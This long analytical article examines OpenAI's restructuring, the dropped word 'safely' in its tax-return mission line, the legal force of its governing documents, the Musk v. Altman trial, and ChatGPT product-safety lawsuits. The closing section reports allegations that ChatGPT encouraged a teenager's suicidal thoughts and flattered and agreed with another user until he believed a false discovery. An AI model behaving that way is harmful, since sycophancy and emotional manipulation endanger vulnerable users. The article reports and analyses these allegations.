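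Shareholders could also push the board toward profit, though it would be difficult. According to Not For Private Gain, they can remove a director with a two-thirds vote, but can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the Foundation voted its original 26% stake against a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to support it. That proportion falls as new investors dilute the Foundation's stake, and would be about 85% if the stake were 22%. The overlap between the boards is a more immediate problem because it affects every decision.

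The campaign also thinks the Foundation's warrant could make the committee less cautious. Because the warrant pays out only if the share price reaches its target within 15 years, a long delay for safety could cost the Foundation money even if the company eventually became just as valuable.

### What the coalition counts as gains

Not For Private Gain opposed the restructuring and still considers it "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's mission. But it called the final deal a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's control and, with it, most of the attorneys general's power to oversee the company.

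The campaign's most important gains are the rule that safety decisions must serve only the mission, the committee's approval right, and the Foundation's sole power to appoint directors. The campaign also welcomed the promise to use the Charter and the requirement for an independent majority. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the campaign, told Obsolete that the rule on safety decisions and the approval right were "silver linings", but that the overlap between the boards undermined the Foundation's power to appoint directors. In the article Claims Journal reprinted, Ebrahim also listed the committee's power to halt releases among steps that might help keep people safe.

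The deal looks worse compared with OpenAI's structure from 2019 to 2025, when the nonprofit managed the whole business and the mission came before profit in every decision. That priority now applies only to safety and security. In 2023 Altman told the Senate that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded them, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell AGI at all. That power could have mattered a great deal, but Microsoft's rights now include AGI, and the Foundation can intervene only through its safety powers and its choice of directors. Not For Private Gain called this a "poignant loss", though it recognised that the old arrangement would have been hard to reconcile with a stock market listing.

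The effect on oversight is less clear. The attorneys general now supervise a charity that controls less of the business than it used to, but they have written terms to check and regular meetings where they can ask about them. Under clause 18, members of a Foundation board committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior executives of the company four times. Under the old structure, an attorney general could investigate OpenAI but had no schedule for doing so. The campaign thinks this could lead to more oversight in practice, if the attorneys general don't simply accept OpenAI's word. For important releases, it wants them to require records made at the time of the decision that show the committee considered only the mission.

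## Whether the mission wording has legal force

Removing "safely" from the tax return almost certainly did not change anyone's legal duties. The duties of OpenAI's directors come from state law, two certificates of incorporation and the agreements with the attorneys general. OpenAI can reword the mission line on Form 990 without changing any of these. The mission in the certificates does have legal force, because directors must follow it and a regulator can go to court to enforce it. But the purpose clause in the nonprofit's certificate did not contain "safely" in either its original or its 2020 version.

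If the certificates did contain the word "safely," directors would probably have to act differently in some cases, though few people could take them to court for ignoring it.

### What the mission line does in law

Willison wrote that the mission line has "actual legal weight" because the IRS can use it to judge whether OpenAI is sticking to its mission and deserves its tax exemption. This is partly right. A charity's return is a sworn statement to a federal agency, and an examiner could compare the mission on it with what the charity did. But the line would only be evidence in such a review, not the standard OpenAI has to meet.

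The IRS instructions support this reading. They let a charity enter "None" if its board has never adopted a mission, so the tax exemption can't depend on following one. It depends on whether the charity's founding documents limit it to charitable purposes and whether its work serves those purposes. AI research for the public's benefit can qualify whether or not the charity promises to do it safely.

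OpenAI could also put "safely" back in its next return without asking anyone, and take it out again a year later. Because OpenAI can rewrite its mission statement every November, the wording doesn't bind it to much.

The IRS is more interested in a charity's organising documents and exemption application than in its mission statement. According to the IRS's *EO operational requirements*, a charity must notify the agency if it amends its organising documents or if its activities change materially from those in its application. OpenAI applied in September 2016. When it registered with California a year later, probably using the same material, it wrote that it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology". That description may matter more to a regulator than "safely" did, although OpenAI was describing an aspiration.

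Altman signed the 2024 return under penalty of perjury, declaring it "true, correct, and complete" to the best of his knowledge. For the mission line, this means only that OpenAI had the mission it reported, and its certificate contained the same sentence. Lying about the mission on the form could be a crime, but failing to achieve the mission or changing it later would not make the statement false.

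A charity must report some changes to its mission, but only if it makes them in its governing documents. The IRS's *Exempt organization annual reporting requirements* lists "exempt purposes or mission" among the changes a charity should summarise in Schedule O. The instructions exclude policies that a board adopts by resolution without amending the governing documents. If "safely" appeared only on the tax form or in a board resolution, OpenAI could remove it without reporting the change.

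On the 2024 return, OpenAI answered "Yes" to the question about significant changes to its governing documents, but listed only the nonprofit's new name. OpenAI didn't have to report that change, because it took effect in October 2025 and the instructions ask only for changes made before the end of the tax year. OpenAI would be unlikely to volunteer a new name but leave out a new mission, so the return suggests that the mission in the certificate stayed the same while the mission line changed.

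Another passage in Schedule O probably matters more for the tax exemption than the missing word. A charity that controls a business has to make sure the business isn't simply enriching private investors. OpenAI wrote that it requires its for-profit subsidiaries' governing documents to "give priority to exempt purposes over maximizing profits". That fits 2024, but since the restructuring the mission has come first only in safety and security decisions. If OpenAI repeated the statement in its return for 2025, the statement would be hard to defend.

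The mission line on Form 990 has very few legal consequences, but other parts of the form do have some. If a charity reports a change in its structure or operations, the IRS generally won't hold the change against its tax exemption for periods that began before the report. This gives OpenAI a good reason to report such changes fully.

### Which documents bind OpenAI

The table ranks OpenAI's main documents roughly by legal force, strongest first.

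| Document | What it contains on safety | Legal force | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation's certificate of incorporation | Nothing explicit in the mission sentence | Defines the charity's purpose | The two attorneys general |
| Company's certificate of incorporation | The same mission, plus the mission-only rule for safety decisions | Binds the company's directors | The Foundation, and shareholders within limits |
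| California memorandum and Delaware statement | Conditions on safety decisions and the safety committee | Agreements with regulators | The attorney general who made each one |
| Frontier Governance Framework | Procedures for managing risks from advanced models | Penalties under state law for breaking it | California |
| OpenAI Charter | Principles on long-term safety and helping a careful rival | Guides how the company carries out its mission | The attorneys general, indirectly |
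| Form 990 | "Safely" in two returns, then a mission line without it | Sworn description | The IRS, mainly as evidence |
| OpenAI's website | General statements | Little, unless they mislead people | Consumer regulators |

The certificates come first because they define each corporation's purpose. A court can stop or undo an act that falls outside a charity's purpose. In April 2025, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* opposed OpenAI's first restructuring plan on this ground, arguing that giving up nonprofit control would be "contrary to the Certificate" and therefore *ultra vires*, or beyond the corporation's powers.

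The letter quoted the mission from the certificate, without "safely", although the latest return on file at the time still had the word in its mission line. The campaigners were trying to stop the plan partly on safety grounds and had good reason to use the strongest wording available, so their choice shows that they thought a regulator would enforce the certificate rather than the return.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also uses the certificate as its standard. Clause 6 requires the Foundation's board to see that the nonprofit carries out its charitable purpose "in accordance with its Certificate of Incorporation". The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, and the San Francisco Superior Court hears any dispute over it. The memorandum sets no fines, so Bonta would probably ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. He relied on information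 from OpenAI when he decided not to oppose the restructuring, and he could reconsider that decision if the information was inaccurate.

The memorandum has two weaknesses as a tool for enforcing safety. First, the parties are Attorney General Bonta and the nonprofit Foundation, and the company that builds the models is not a party in its own right. Bonta may therefore have to act through the Foundation even when his complaint is about the company. Second, Clause 25 rules out any understandings beyond the written terms, so he couldn't easily argue that OpenAI had agreed to keep "safely" in its mission.

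OpenAI's letters to Bonta could still help him interpret those terms. In a May 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) told him that the new company would "operate subject to the same mission as the nonprofit" and also wrote of developing safe AGI. A judge could treat that as evidence of what OpenAI meant by its mission.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework now has more direct legal force on safety than the mission line. OpenAI published it in May 2026 to comply with European rules and SB 53, a California law on the most advanced AI models. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it breaks the framework, but the campaign also considers it a "watered-down version" of the older Preparedness Framework. For example, the older policy requires OpenAI to assess risks from models it uses internally, while the new one mostly covers models it releases. Making voluntary promises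 enforceable generally carries this risk, because the threat of penalties gives companies a reason to promise less.

The Charter's legal force is less certain. It isn't part of the company's certificate, so its promises are harder to enforce than the mission itself. Bonta's clause 4 requires the company to publish the Charter, while Jennings's condition, according to Delaware News, is that the company use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. If OpenAI kept the Charter on its website but ignored those principles, Jennings would have a clearer case than Bonta.

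In September 2026, seven months after the removal of "safely" became news, Not For Private Gain reviewed OpenAI's compliance with each condition. It rated OpenAI "compliant" on keeping the nonprofit's mission unchanged and giving the company the same mission, and found no public change to the mission since the restructuring. The campaigners criticised OpenAI on many other points, but did not treat the new tax form as a change of mission.

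### Who can enforce the charity's mission

The state attorneys general are the main enforcers because a charity serves the public, which can't easily represent itself in court. Jennings has authority because the Foundation is a Delaware corporation. Bonta has it because the Foundation operates and holds assets in California, where the attorney general is primarily responsible for ensuring that charities comply with their articles of incorporation.

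The Foundation's directors owe duties to the nonprofit, the mission and its "public beneficiaries", according to clause 5 of the memorandum. But members of the public generally lack standing, the legal right to bring a case. If everyone who might benefit from AGI could sue over the Foundation's decisions, there would be billions of potential plaintiffs. The drawback of this rule is that the public depends on two elected officials to enforce the duties, and they have limited staff and other priorities.

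Donors usually have little more power than the public. An outright gift belongs to the charity, and the donor generally can't sue over how it is used. A donor who attached written conditions to the gift or kept a right to enforce them has a better chance. Musk, one of OpenAI's early donors, has sued OpenAI over its use of his donations.

A donor would also find it hard to argue that "safely" in the mission line had persuaded them to give. The nonprofit received $4,433 in contributions in 2024, the first full year in which a donor could have read that wording on a filed return.

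Charity law also restricts changes to the purpose itself. In its 2015 certificate, OpenAI "irrevocably dedicated" its property to its stated purposes. The nonprofit's members must approve amendments, but the directors are the members, so the board can approve them itself. An attorney general can still argue that money OpenAI received under an old purpose must be used for that purpose.

Under the traditional doctrine of *cy pres*, from a French phrase meaning "as near as possible", a court can redirect a charity's money to a similar purpose if the original one becomes impossible or impractical. A charity can't normally switch purposes just because its board prefers another. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a California appeals court ruled that a hospital charity couldn't give up its hospital and spend the proceeds on clinics, even though both would have served the sick.

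If OpenAI had removed "safely" from its certificate, an attorney general could have similarly argued that assets OpenAI had built up for safe AI couldn't be used for AI in general. The tax form alone can't support that argument, and the original certificate had no express condition about safety.

### Who can enforce the company's mission

Different rules apply to OpenAI Group because it is a for-profit company. Sections 362 and 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* require directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the public benefit stated in the certificate of incorporation, and the best interests of people "materially affected by the corporation's conduct". When OpenAI announced its revised plan in May 2025, it mentioned only shareholders and the mission.

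The third interest would cover a ChatGPT user who came to harm, or someone whose computer an OpenAI model attacked. Outside the special rule for safety decisions, directors can't ignore such people just because the mission omits "safely". Every two years, the company must also give shareholders a statement on how it has promoted these people's interests. Section 362 also defines a public benefit corporation as one meant to operate "in a responsible and sustainable manner".

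Delaware law makes these duties hard to enforce. Under section 365, directors owe the public no duty based on its interest in the company's mission. Their balancing decisions satisfy their duties to the company and its shareholders if the directors are informed and disinterested and the decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A failure to balance also does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the rules on directors' personal liability, unless the directors have a conflict of interest or the certificate provides otherwise. A director who sincerely made a bad trade-off would therefore be unlikely to pay damages.

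Section 367 allows shareholders to sue over the balance only if they together own at least 2% of the company's shares, a stake worth about $17 billion at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. For a listed company, the threshold is 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. A stock market listing would let a group of fairly ordinary investors bring a case that only a few very large shareholders could bring today.

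This could help or hurt safety. Some investors might buy shares to challenge a reckless release. Others could use the same right to complain that directors had sacrificed too much profit for the mission, and investors with that complaint are likely to have more money for lawyers. Because the courts defer to directors, both groups would probably lose in all but extreme cases.

Section 367's 2% threshold applies to suits to enforce the duty to balance. A shareholder who accused directors of breaking the mission-only rule on safety might argue that this is a different claim, to which the threshold doesn't apply. A shareholder might also challenge the rule itself. Section 365 requires directors to balance all three interests, and under section 361 the special requirements for public benefit corporations override Delaware's general corporate law where the two differ. OpenAI wrote the mission-only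 rule under section 141(a), which is part of that general law.

The attorneys general evidently thought the rule was valid, and Not For Private Gain also assumed in May 2025 that a certificate could put the mission first. That seems the better view, since investors buy their shares knowing about the rule. But the statute doesn't explicitly settle the point, and it would be unfortunate if a shareholder could challenge OpenAI's most important safety condition.

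In practice, the Foundation's power to replace the company's directors is stronger than any lawsuit, because the Foundation wouldn't need to prove that they had broken the law. Not For Private Gain argues that if the Foundation failed to act, an attorney general could intervene against the Foundation's own directors for keeping people who undermine the mission. A state official can therefore enforce the public's interest in the company's mission indirectly, by supervising the Foundation, which supervises the company.

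Many of the same people sit on the boards of both the Foundation and the company. They owe duties to the public only as Foundation directors, even when they discuss the same model in both roles.

### A safety rule that refers to a mission without "safely"

Under clause 8 of the memorandum, the company's directors have to judge safety decisions by a mission that mentions only benefit.

The clause's wording makes this problem slightly worse because it also rules out "any other interest" besides the mission. Read literally, this excludes the interests of people a product might harm, even though directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation would have to weigh them. The attorneys general can't have intended that. A sensible court would count those people as part of humanity, but their protection would then depend entirely on how the court reads the mission.

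There are still good reasons to read the mission as including safety. Harm reduces benefit, and the words "all of humanity" make it difficult to disregard the people harmed. Courts also try to avoid interpretations that make a rule pointless, and a rule that safety decisions must serve only the mission would make little sense if the mission had nothing to do with safety. Jennings's phrase "public safety mission" supports this reading, and her condition on the Charter connects the mission to a document with a section on long-term safety.

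OpenAI's old tax returns also support this reading. The AGI sentence had been in the nonprofit's certificate since 2020, so the charity's legal purpose was the same as it is now when OpenAI wrote in its returns for 2022 and 2023, under penalty of perjury, that its mission was AI that "safely benefits humanity". An attorney general could use those returns as evidence that OpenAI understood the purpose to include safety, and the mission line could then have some of the legal weight Willison gave it. Deleting "safely" from a later return doesn't remove that evidence, though OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the newer, shorter line is the accurate one.

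But implied safety is weaker than an explicit requirement. Directors who only have to show a benefit can argue that larger gains outweigh the harms. With "safely" in the mission, they would also have to show that the risk was acceptable, however large the benefit. This is the strongest version of Ebrahim's concern about accountability.

Even if the certificate included the word "safely", directors would still have plenty of discretion. No useful technology is completely safe, so they would have to decide how much risk the word allows, and a court would be reluctant to overrule them. The word would probably matter most in the boardroom, where a cautious director could cite it when asking colleagues to explain why a release was safe. They would find a requirement in the certificate harder to dismiss than one director's interpretation of "benefits".

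### How the wording could change a decision

Suppose OpenAI has a new model that, over the next six months, would earn it $10 billion and save 80,000 lives by speeding up medical research. Someone might also use the model to create a disease that kills a million people. OpenAI could eliminate this risk by delaying the release for six months, but it would lose the money and the 80,000 people would die.

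Experts disagree about the risk. The company's staff put the chance of the attack at 1 in 1,000, which means 1,000 expected deaths. Outside testers put it at 1 in 20, or 50,000 expected deaths, and a government laboratory at 1 in 10, or 100,000.

The table shows whether directors could justify releasing the model now. It assumes that each mission is in the company's certificate, since wording on a tax form would not bind the directors. "Balancing" means the ordinary Delaware rule, under which shareholders' interests count.

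| Mission and rule | Risk of 1 in 1,000 | Risk of 1 in 20 | Risk of 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 wording, balancing | Yes | Possibly | Possibly |
| Present wording, balancing | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Present wording, clause 8 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2023 wording, clause 8 | Probably | No | No |

The third row is closest to OpenAI's actual position. At a risk of 1 in 20, the model would save more people than it would be expected to kill, so directors could argue that releasing it benefits humanity. They could also reasonably decline to release it by giving extra weight to avoiding a catastrophe. At 1 in 10, the expected deaths exceed the lives saved, and clause 8 prevents directors from using the $10 billion to make up the difference.

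If the mission also includes "safely", the answer changes at a risk of 1 in 20. Few people would call a product safe if it had a 5% chance of killing a million people, however many others it saved. The 2023 wording also included a goal to "responsibly deploy safe AI technology", which would make an immediate release even harder to defend.

"Safely" would constrain directors less on its own. In the first row, it is part of only one of the three interests that directors balance, so they might still argue that the money and the medical benefits outweighed it. At a risk of 1 in 10, OpenAI's present mission with clause 8 is stricter than the 2023 mission without the clause. If the attorneys general could have had only one of the two, they were probably right to choose clause 8, which excludes profit, but they could have asked for both.

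The choice of estimate matters more than either. If the directors accept the staff's figure of 1 in 1,000, they can probably justify the release under all four versions. They might accept it honestly, or find it more convincing because $10 billion depends on it. The Safety and Security Committee could still halt the release if it believed the outside testers. If it didn't, an attorney general who suspected that money had influenced the decision would need evidence of how the directors chose between the estimates. The memorandum doesn't require the directors to record their reasons.

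## What the Musk v. Altman trial decided about the mission

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is the only case in which lawyers have argued about its founding mission at trial, but it ended without a ruling on what the mission requires. On 18 May 2026, a jury in Oakland, California, found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed his claims. Her earlier rulings are more relevant than the verdict to the dispute over "safely", because in them she addressed who can enforce a charity's purpose and quoted several early descriptions of OpenAI's purpose.

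### What Musk had to prove

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for its office space. He left the board in February 2018. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman in the federal court for the Northern District of California (No. 4:24-cv-04722), alleging that they had turned the charity he funded into a business and enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them.

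Musk originally made 26 claims. By 10 April 2026, four were due to go to trial against OpenAI and one against Microsoft, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2026). The table summarises what Musk had to prove for each, based on the judge's ruling of 15 January, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw).

| Claim | What Musk had to prove | What happened |
|---|---|---|
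| Breach of charitable trust | He gave property for a specific charitable purpose, intending to create a trust, and OpenAI broke its terms | Dismissed as too late |
| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI received a benefit and unjustly kept it at his expense | Dismissed as too late |
| Fraud | OpenAI's leaders knowingly misled him to make him rely on them, and he reasonably did so and lost by it | Musk dropped it |
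| Constructive fraud | OpenAI owed him a duty of trust and broke it, and he relied on OpenAI and lost by it | Musk dropped it |
| Aiding and abetting (Microsoft) | Microsoft knew OpenAI was breaking a duty and gave it substantial help | Dismissed with the others |

On Friday 24 April, the judge accepted Musk's request to drop the fraud claims, according to *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026). Jury selection began the following Monday.

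Of Musk's claims, the one about a charitable trust was most closely related to the mission. A donor who gives a hospital money for medical research can create a trust that requires the hospital to spend the money on research, but a gift for the hospital's general purposes does not create one. Musk therefore had to show that his gifts came with terms, and he named two, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit.

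Musk did not say that he had given OpenAI money on condition that it build AI safely, although in November 2024 he had asked the court to stop it "abandoning its mission as a safety-first charitable organization". Even if he had won, the court would probably have ruled on OpenAI's nonprofit status and openness without deciding whether its mission includes safety.

When Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring in early 2025, she considered it a toss-up whether a charitable trust existed, as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported. In January 2026 she found enough conflicting evidence for a trial.

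Some of that evidence was embarrassing for OpenAI. In September 2017 Musk threatened to stop funding it unless the others committed to the nonprofit. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about that structure, and Brockman also reassured Musk. In November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that he didn't want to say they were committed, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a social purpose.) The notes are good evidence that Brockman was thinking about a for-profit company while Musk was being told otherwise, but they don't show that anyone wanted to give up on safety.

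### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations had no conditions attached, according to The Decoder (2026). OpenAI also said it had never promised to stay a nonprofit forever, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported, and that it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. Its lawyers repeatedly pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the company was now worth roughly $200 billion, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

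OpenAI also argued that Musk himself had been willing to give up the nonprofit structure if he was in charge. In early 2018 he suggested that Tesla, his car company, absorb OpenAI, or that he own most of a new for-profit arm. The other founders refused. The judge viewed Musk more favorably, writing that although he wanted OpenAI to "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", he insisted throughout the discussions that it remain a "philanthropic endeavor". His proposals make it harder to believe that he objected to commercial funding on principle, but they don't establish what terms he had attached to his earlier gifts.

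OpenAI (2025) gave a harsher explanation for the lawsuit in its counterclaims of April 2025, writing that Musk had made it "his project to take down OpenAI" and to build a competitor that would take the lead "not for humanity but for Elon Musk". It accused him of press attacks, harassing legal claims and a "sham bid" for its assets. In January 2026 it called the suit "baseless" and part of a "pattern of harassment", in a statement quoted by Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Musk owns a rival AI company, so OpenAI's suspicion is reasonable, but his claim could be correct even if his motives were selfish.

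OpenAI won the case by arguing that Musk had sued too late. It said he could not sue over harm from before August 2021, three years before he filed, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The limit for unjust enrichment was two years. Both periods start when the person suing discovers the wrong or should have discovered it.

OpenAI had plenty of evidence that Musk knew early:

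- Musk testified that he began to suspect he was being "swindled" in 2017.
- Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit arm in August 2018, and a draft of its public announcement in March 2019.
- In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually, and that he learned how far it had gone only in 2023, when Microsoft's $10 billion investment became public. He had some grounds for this. Altman had told him in 2019 that investors in the new company "should never expect a profit", and the judge found no evidence that Altman gave him details of the cap on profits or told him that OpenAI had moved substantially all of the nonprofit's assets into the company.

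The cap was also looser than it sounded. Under the 2023 deal, Microsoft could at first collect up to $60 billion, but that limit would rise by 20% a year from January 2025, passing $370 billion after ten increases. Musk couldn't have known those terms in 2020, but he had said publicly that Microsoft had captured the charity, so he can hardly claim he had no reason to investigate.

### The verdict and the appeal

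After a three-week trial, the jurors deliberated for less than two hours. They never got past the first question on the verdict form and found that both remaining claims had been filed too late, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The nine-person jury was advisory, so the final decision was the judge's. She immediately accepted the jury's finding, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it (Michigan Public, 2026), and also dismissed the claim against Microsoft (Fortune, 2026).

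The court therefore did not decide whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI broke its terms, or whether its leaders enriched themselves unfairly. Musk was right that nobody had ruled on the merits, but the verdict doesn't support his further claim that there was "no question" Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. He might also have lost on the merits. Fortune's Jeremy Kahn wrote during the first week that most legal analysts considered the case weak.

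The court also ordered no remedy, so OpenAI kept its new structure, its leaders and its money. The judge had split the trial in two, with a second phase on remedies only if Musk won the first, according to the Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*.

Musk changed his demands shortly before the trial. In January 2026 he wanted OpenAI's nonprofit to pay him personally more than $100 billion, which was odd because he said he was defending that charity. On 7 April he asked instead for any money to go to the nonprofit. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the October 2025 restructuring, and supervise OpenAI's future product releases and fundraising.

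OpenAI objected that Musk had never mentioned most of this before and had no right to ask for it. It also pointed out that Musk's nonprofit expert, David Schizer, had testified that he was concerned about "earlier" restructurings, not the 2025 one. The testimony is awkward for critics who connect the removal of "safely" with the 2025 deal, since Schizer was more worried about what OpenAI had done years before.

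On the day of the verdict, Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026). The appeal is unconfirmed as of 5 December 2026. The Decoder wrote in a headline that he "appeals", but its article reported only that he planned to.

Musk may be waiting to appeal. In federal court, a party can usually appeal only after the judge has decided every claim in the case, unless she enters a separate judgment on some of them. Gonzalez Rogers had left Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims for later. *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) reports that in July he won an order that could lead her to consider the antitrust claims. Those claims are about competition, so they are unlikely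 to produce a ruling on the mission.

The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the date when Musk should have known is a question of fact (Fortune, 2026), and appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. The advisory jury's verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit would therefore review the judge's decision, not the jury's. If Musk won the appeal, he would most likely get another trial, so a ruling on what the mission requires would still be a long way off.

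### Evidence about the wording

The best material on the mission comes from documents that the two sides filed before the trial. In her January ruling, Gonzalez Rogers quoted OpenAI's founding purpose from its 2015 certificate, which doesn't mention safety. But she also quoted an early document in which the founders agreed that "safety should be a first-class requirement". She listed this among the undisputed facts, but noted that the parties might disagree about what those facts meant.

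This supports the argument that the short mission includes safety, because it shows that safety was part of the founders' plan from the beginning, even though they left it out of the legal purpose. An attorney general could cite the same document, but it would carry less weight than a finding after a trial, because the judge mentioned it only as background and didn't have to decide what OpenAI owed anyone as a result.

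The record also includes a Microsoft presentation from August 2016 that described OpenAI as a nonprofit whose goal was to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Microsoft was then supplying OpenAI with discounted computing power, so OpenAI evidently described itself this way to its backers as well as to the IRS.

By February 2022 Altman was discussing a different arrangement with Microsoft. One aim was to "[r]emove [the] Nonprofit from formal control", almost three years before OpenAI first announced a plan to do so. OpenAI still called itself "unconstrained" in its tax returns for 2022 and 2023. This evidence strengthens the suspicion that this part of the mission statement was out of date long before OpenAI deleted it.

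The judge quoted OpenAI's 2019 statement that its mission was "ensuring the creation and adoption of safe and beneficial AGI". She did not quote the shorter sentence now on the tax form, or consider whether OpenAI had changed its purpose by changing its words. OpenAI had told her court in 2025 that it had had one mission since its founding. In FindLaw's copy of the ruling, she neither accepts nor rejects that claim.

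It is unclear whether anyone at the trial mentioned the deletion of "safely", but it would have been a side issue at most. The two sides had finished exchanging evidence by mid-January 2026, a month before Ebrahim reported the change, and safety was not among the terms Musk said he had attached to his gifts. The judge told Musk's lawyers that the risk of AI causing human extinction was outside the scope of the trial. OpenAI directors did testify about how the company oversees safety, as Not For Private Gain recounts, but that is a separate matter from the wording of the mission statement.

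### What the case means for private enforcement

Gonzalez Rogers sided with donors on one issue, ruling that in California a donor who creates a charitable trust can sue to enforce it, even if the money went through an intermediary. OpenAI had argued that Musk had no such right, partly because he gave much of the money through donor-advised funds. These are accounts at another charity, which legally owns the money and usually follows the donor's advice about where to send it.

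She relied partly on a 2005 case in which a donor paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles. The university took the money but did not appoint anyone qualified. A California appeals court let the donor sue, even though the attorney general could also have sued.

The victory is narrow. Other judges don't have to follow a trial court's ruling, and the two sides were still arguing about Musk's right to sue after the trial had begun. On 30 April they filed briefs on whether OpenAI had "solicited" his donations, according to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026). The ruling also helps only donors who can show that they gave for a specific purpose, not those who gave because they liked OpenAI's mission statement.

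Donors may also be limited in the remedies they can seek. Gonzalez Rogers ruled in May 2025 that Musk could not sue on the nonprofit's behalf. When he later asked for the money to go to the charity, OpenAI argued that her ruling barred that claim. If OpenAI is right, a donor may be able to ask for money for himself but not for the repair of the charity, which is what the public would want. The judge didn't have to resolve this because Musk lost for suing too late.

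The time limit is a serious obstacle too, because charities often change gradually, and by the time a donor has enough evidence of a breach, it may be too late to sue. Suppose someone had given OpenAI money in 2024 on the written condition that it build AI safely, and considered the new mission line a breach. The return became public in November 2025, so under a three-year limit they would have until about November 2028 to sue. The deadline would be earlier if they had reason to suspect a breach before the return became public.

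The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that private individuals are an unreliable way to enforce a nonprofit's purpose. That seems right, since Musk lost despite advantages that few other OpenAI donors could come close to matching. He could afford years of litigation, had been one of the largest donors, and had emails from the founders about the structure he wanted.

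The verdict doesn't prevent the attorneys general from enforcing the mission. They were not parties to the case, and what Musk knew in 2020 has no bearing on what they knew. In April 2025, California's attorney general declined to join the suit. OpenAI told the court that the orders Musk wanted would "displace the ongoing supervisory role" of the two attorneys general, so it would be awkward for OpenAI to play down that role if either of them went to court over the mission.

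## Product-safety lawsuits and whether the missing word matters in them

The removal of "safely" will probably make little difference to the lawsuits over ChatGPT's safety. Most of them depend on how OpenAI designed the product and what it knew about the risks, and a court can decide both without considering how OpenAI's tax return words its mission. The mission matters more when plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of misleading people about safety. Florida makes that accusation and quotes OpenAI's mission to support it, but it relies on a statement that OpenAI still publishes, not on the deleted word.

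In the article Claims Journal reprinted, Ebrahim called the deletion newsworthy because OpenAI faced "several lawsuits" over the safety of its products. That understated the number pending, which was at least eight when Altman signed the return on 17 November 2025 and at least 13 when Ebrahim's article appeared three months later.

### The private suits

Matthew and Maria Raine filed the earliest of the eight lawsuits, *Raine v. OpenAI*, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16. His parents' lawyers announced the case in Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025). Adam had started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork seven months before his death. The Raines allege that it became his closest confidant, drew him away from his family and encouraged his suicidal thoughts.

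In their amended complaint, they blame features that OpenAI built into GPT-4o, the model Adam used, including its memory for personal details, imitation of human empathy and tendency to agree with users. They also allege that OpenAI loosened its rules on self-harm twice. In May 2024, five days before releasing GPT-4o, it replaced an instruction to refuse conversations about self-harm with an instruction to continue them. In February 2025, it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content.

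The Raines are also suing unnamed investors, accusing them of pressing OpenAI to release GPT-4o quickly even though this would cut short its safety tests. Ebrahim worries that the new corporate structure will create this kind of pressure. If the Raines are right, investors were already applying it 17 months before the restructuring, when their profits were still capped.

The family makes seven claims. Two are for strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, and two are for negligence, which does. In each pair, one claim concerns ChatGPT's design and the other a failure to warn about its dangers. The other three are for unfair competition, wrongful death, and harm that Adam could have sued over had he lived. His parents want damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users.

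Seven more suits followed in November 2025. Families filed four of them over the deaths of Zane Shamblin, Amaurie Lacey, Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti. Allan Brooks, Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin filed the other three over harm to themselves. The plaintiffs' lawyers came from the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center, a firm that had previously focused on social media companies.

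The harm in these cases can differ from the harm in *Raine*. According to a later summary by Florida's attorney general, ChatGPT convinced Brooks over several weeks that he had made a historic mathematical discovery, and he bought a subscription to continue the work. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the conversations and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

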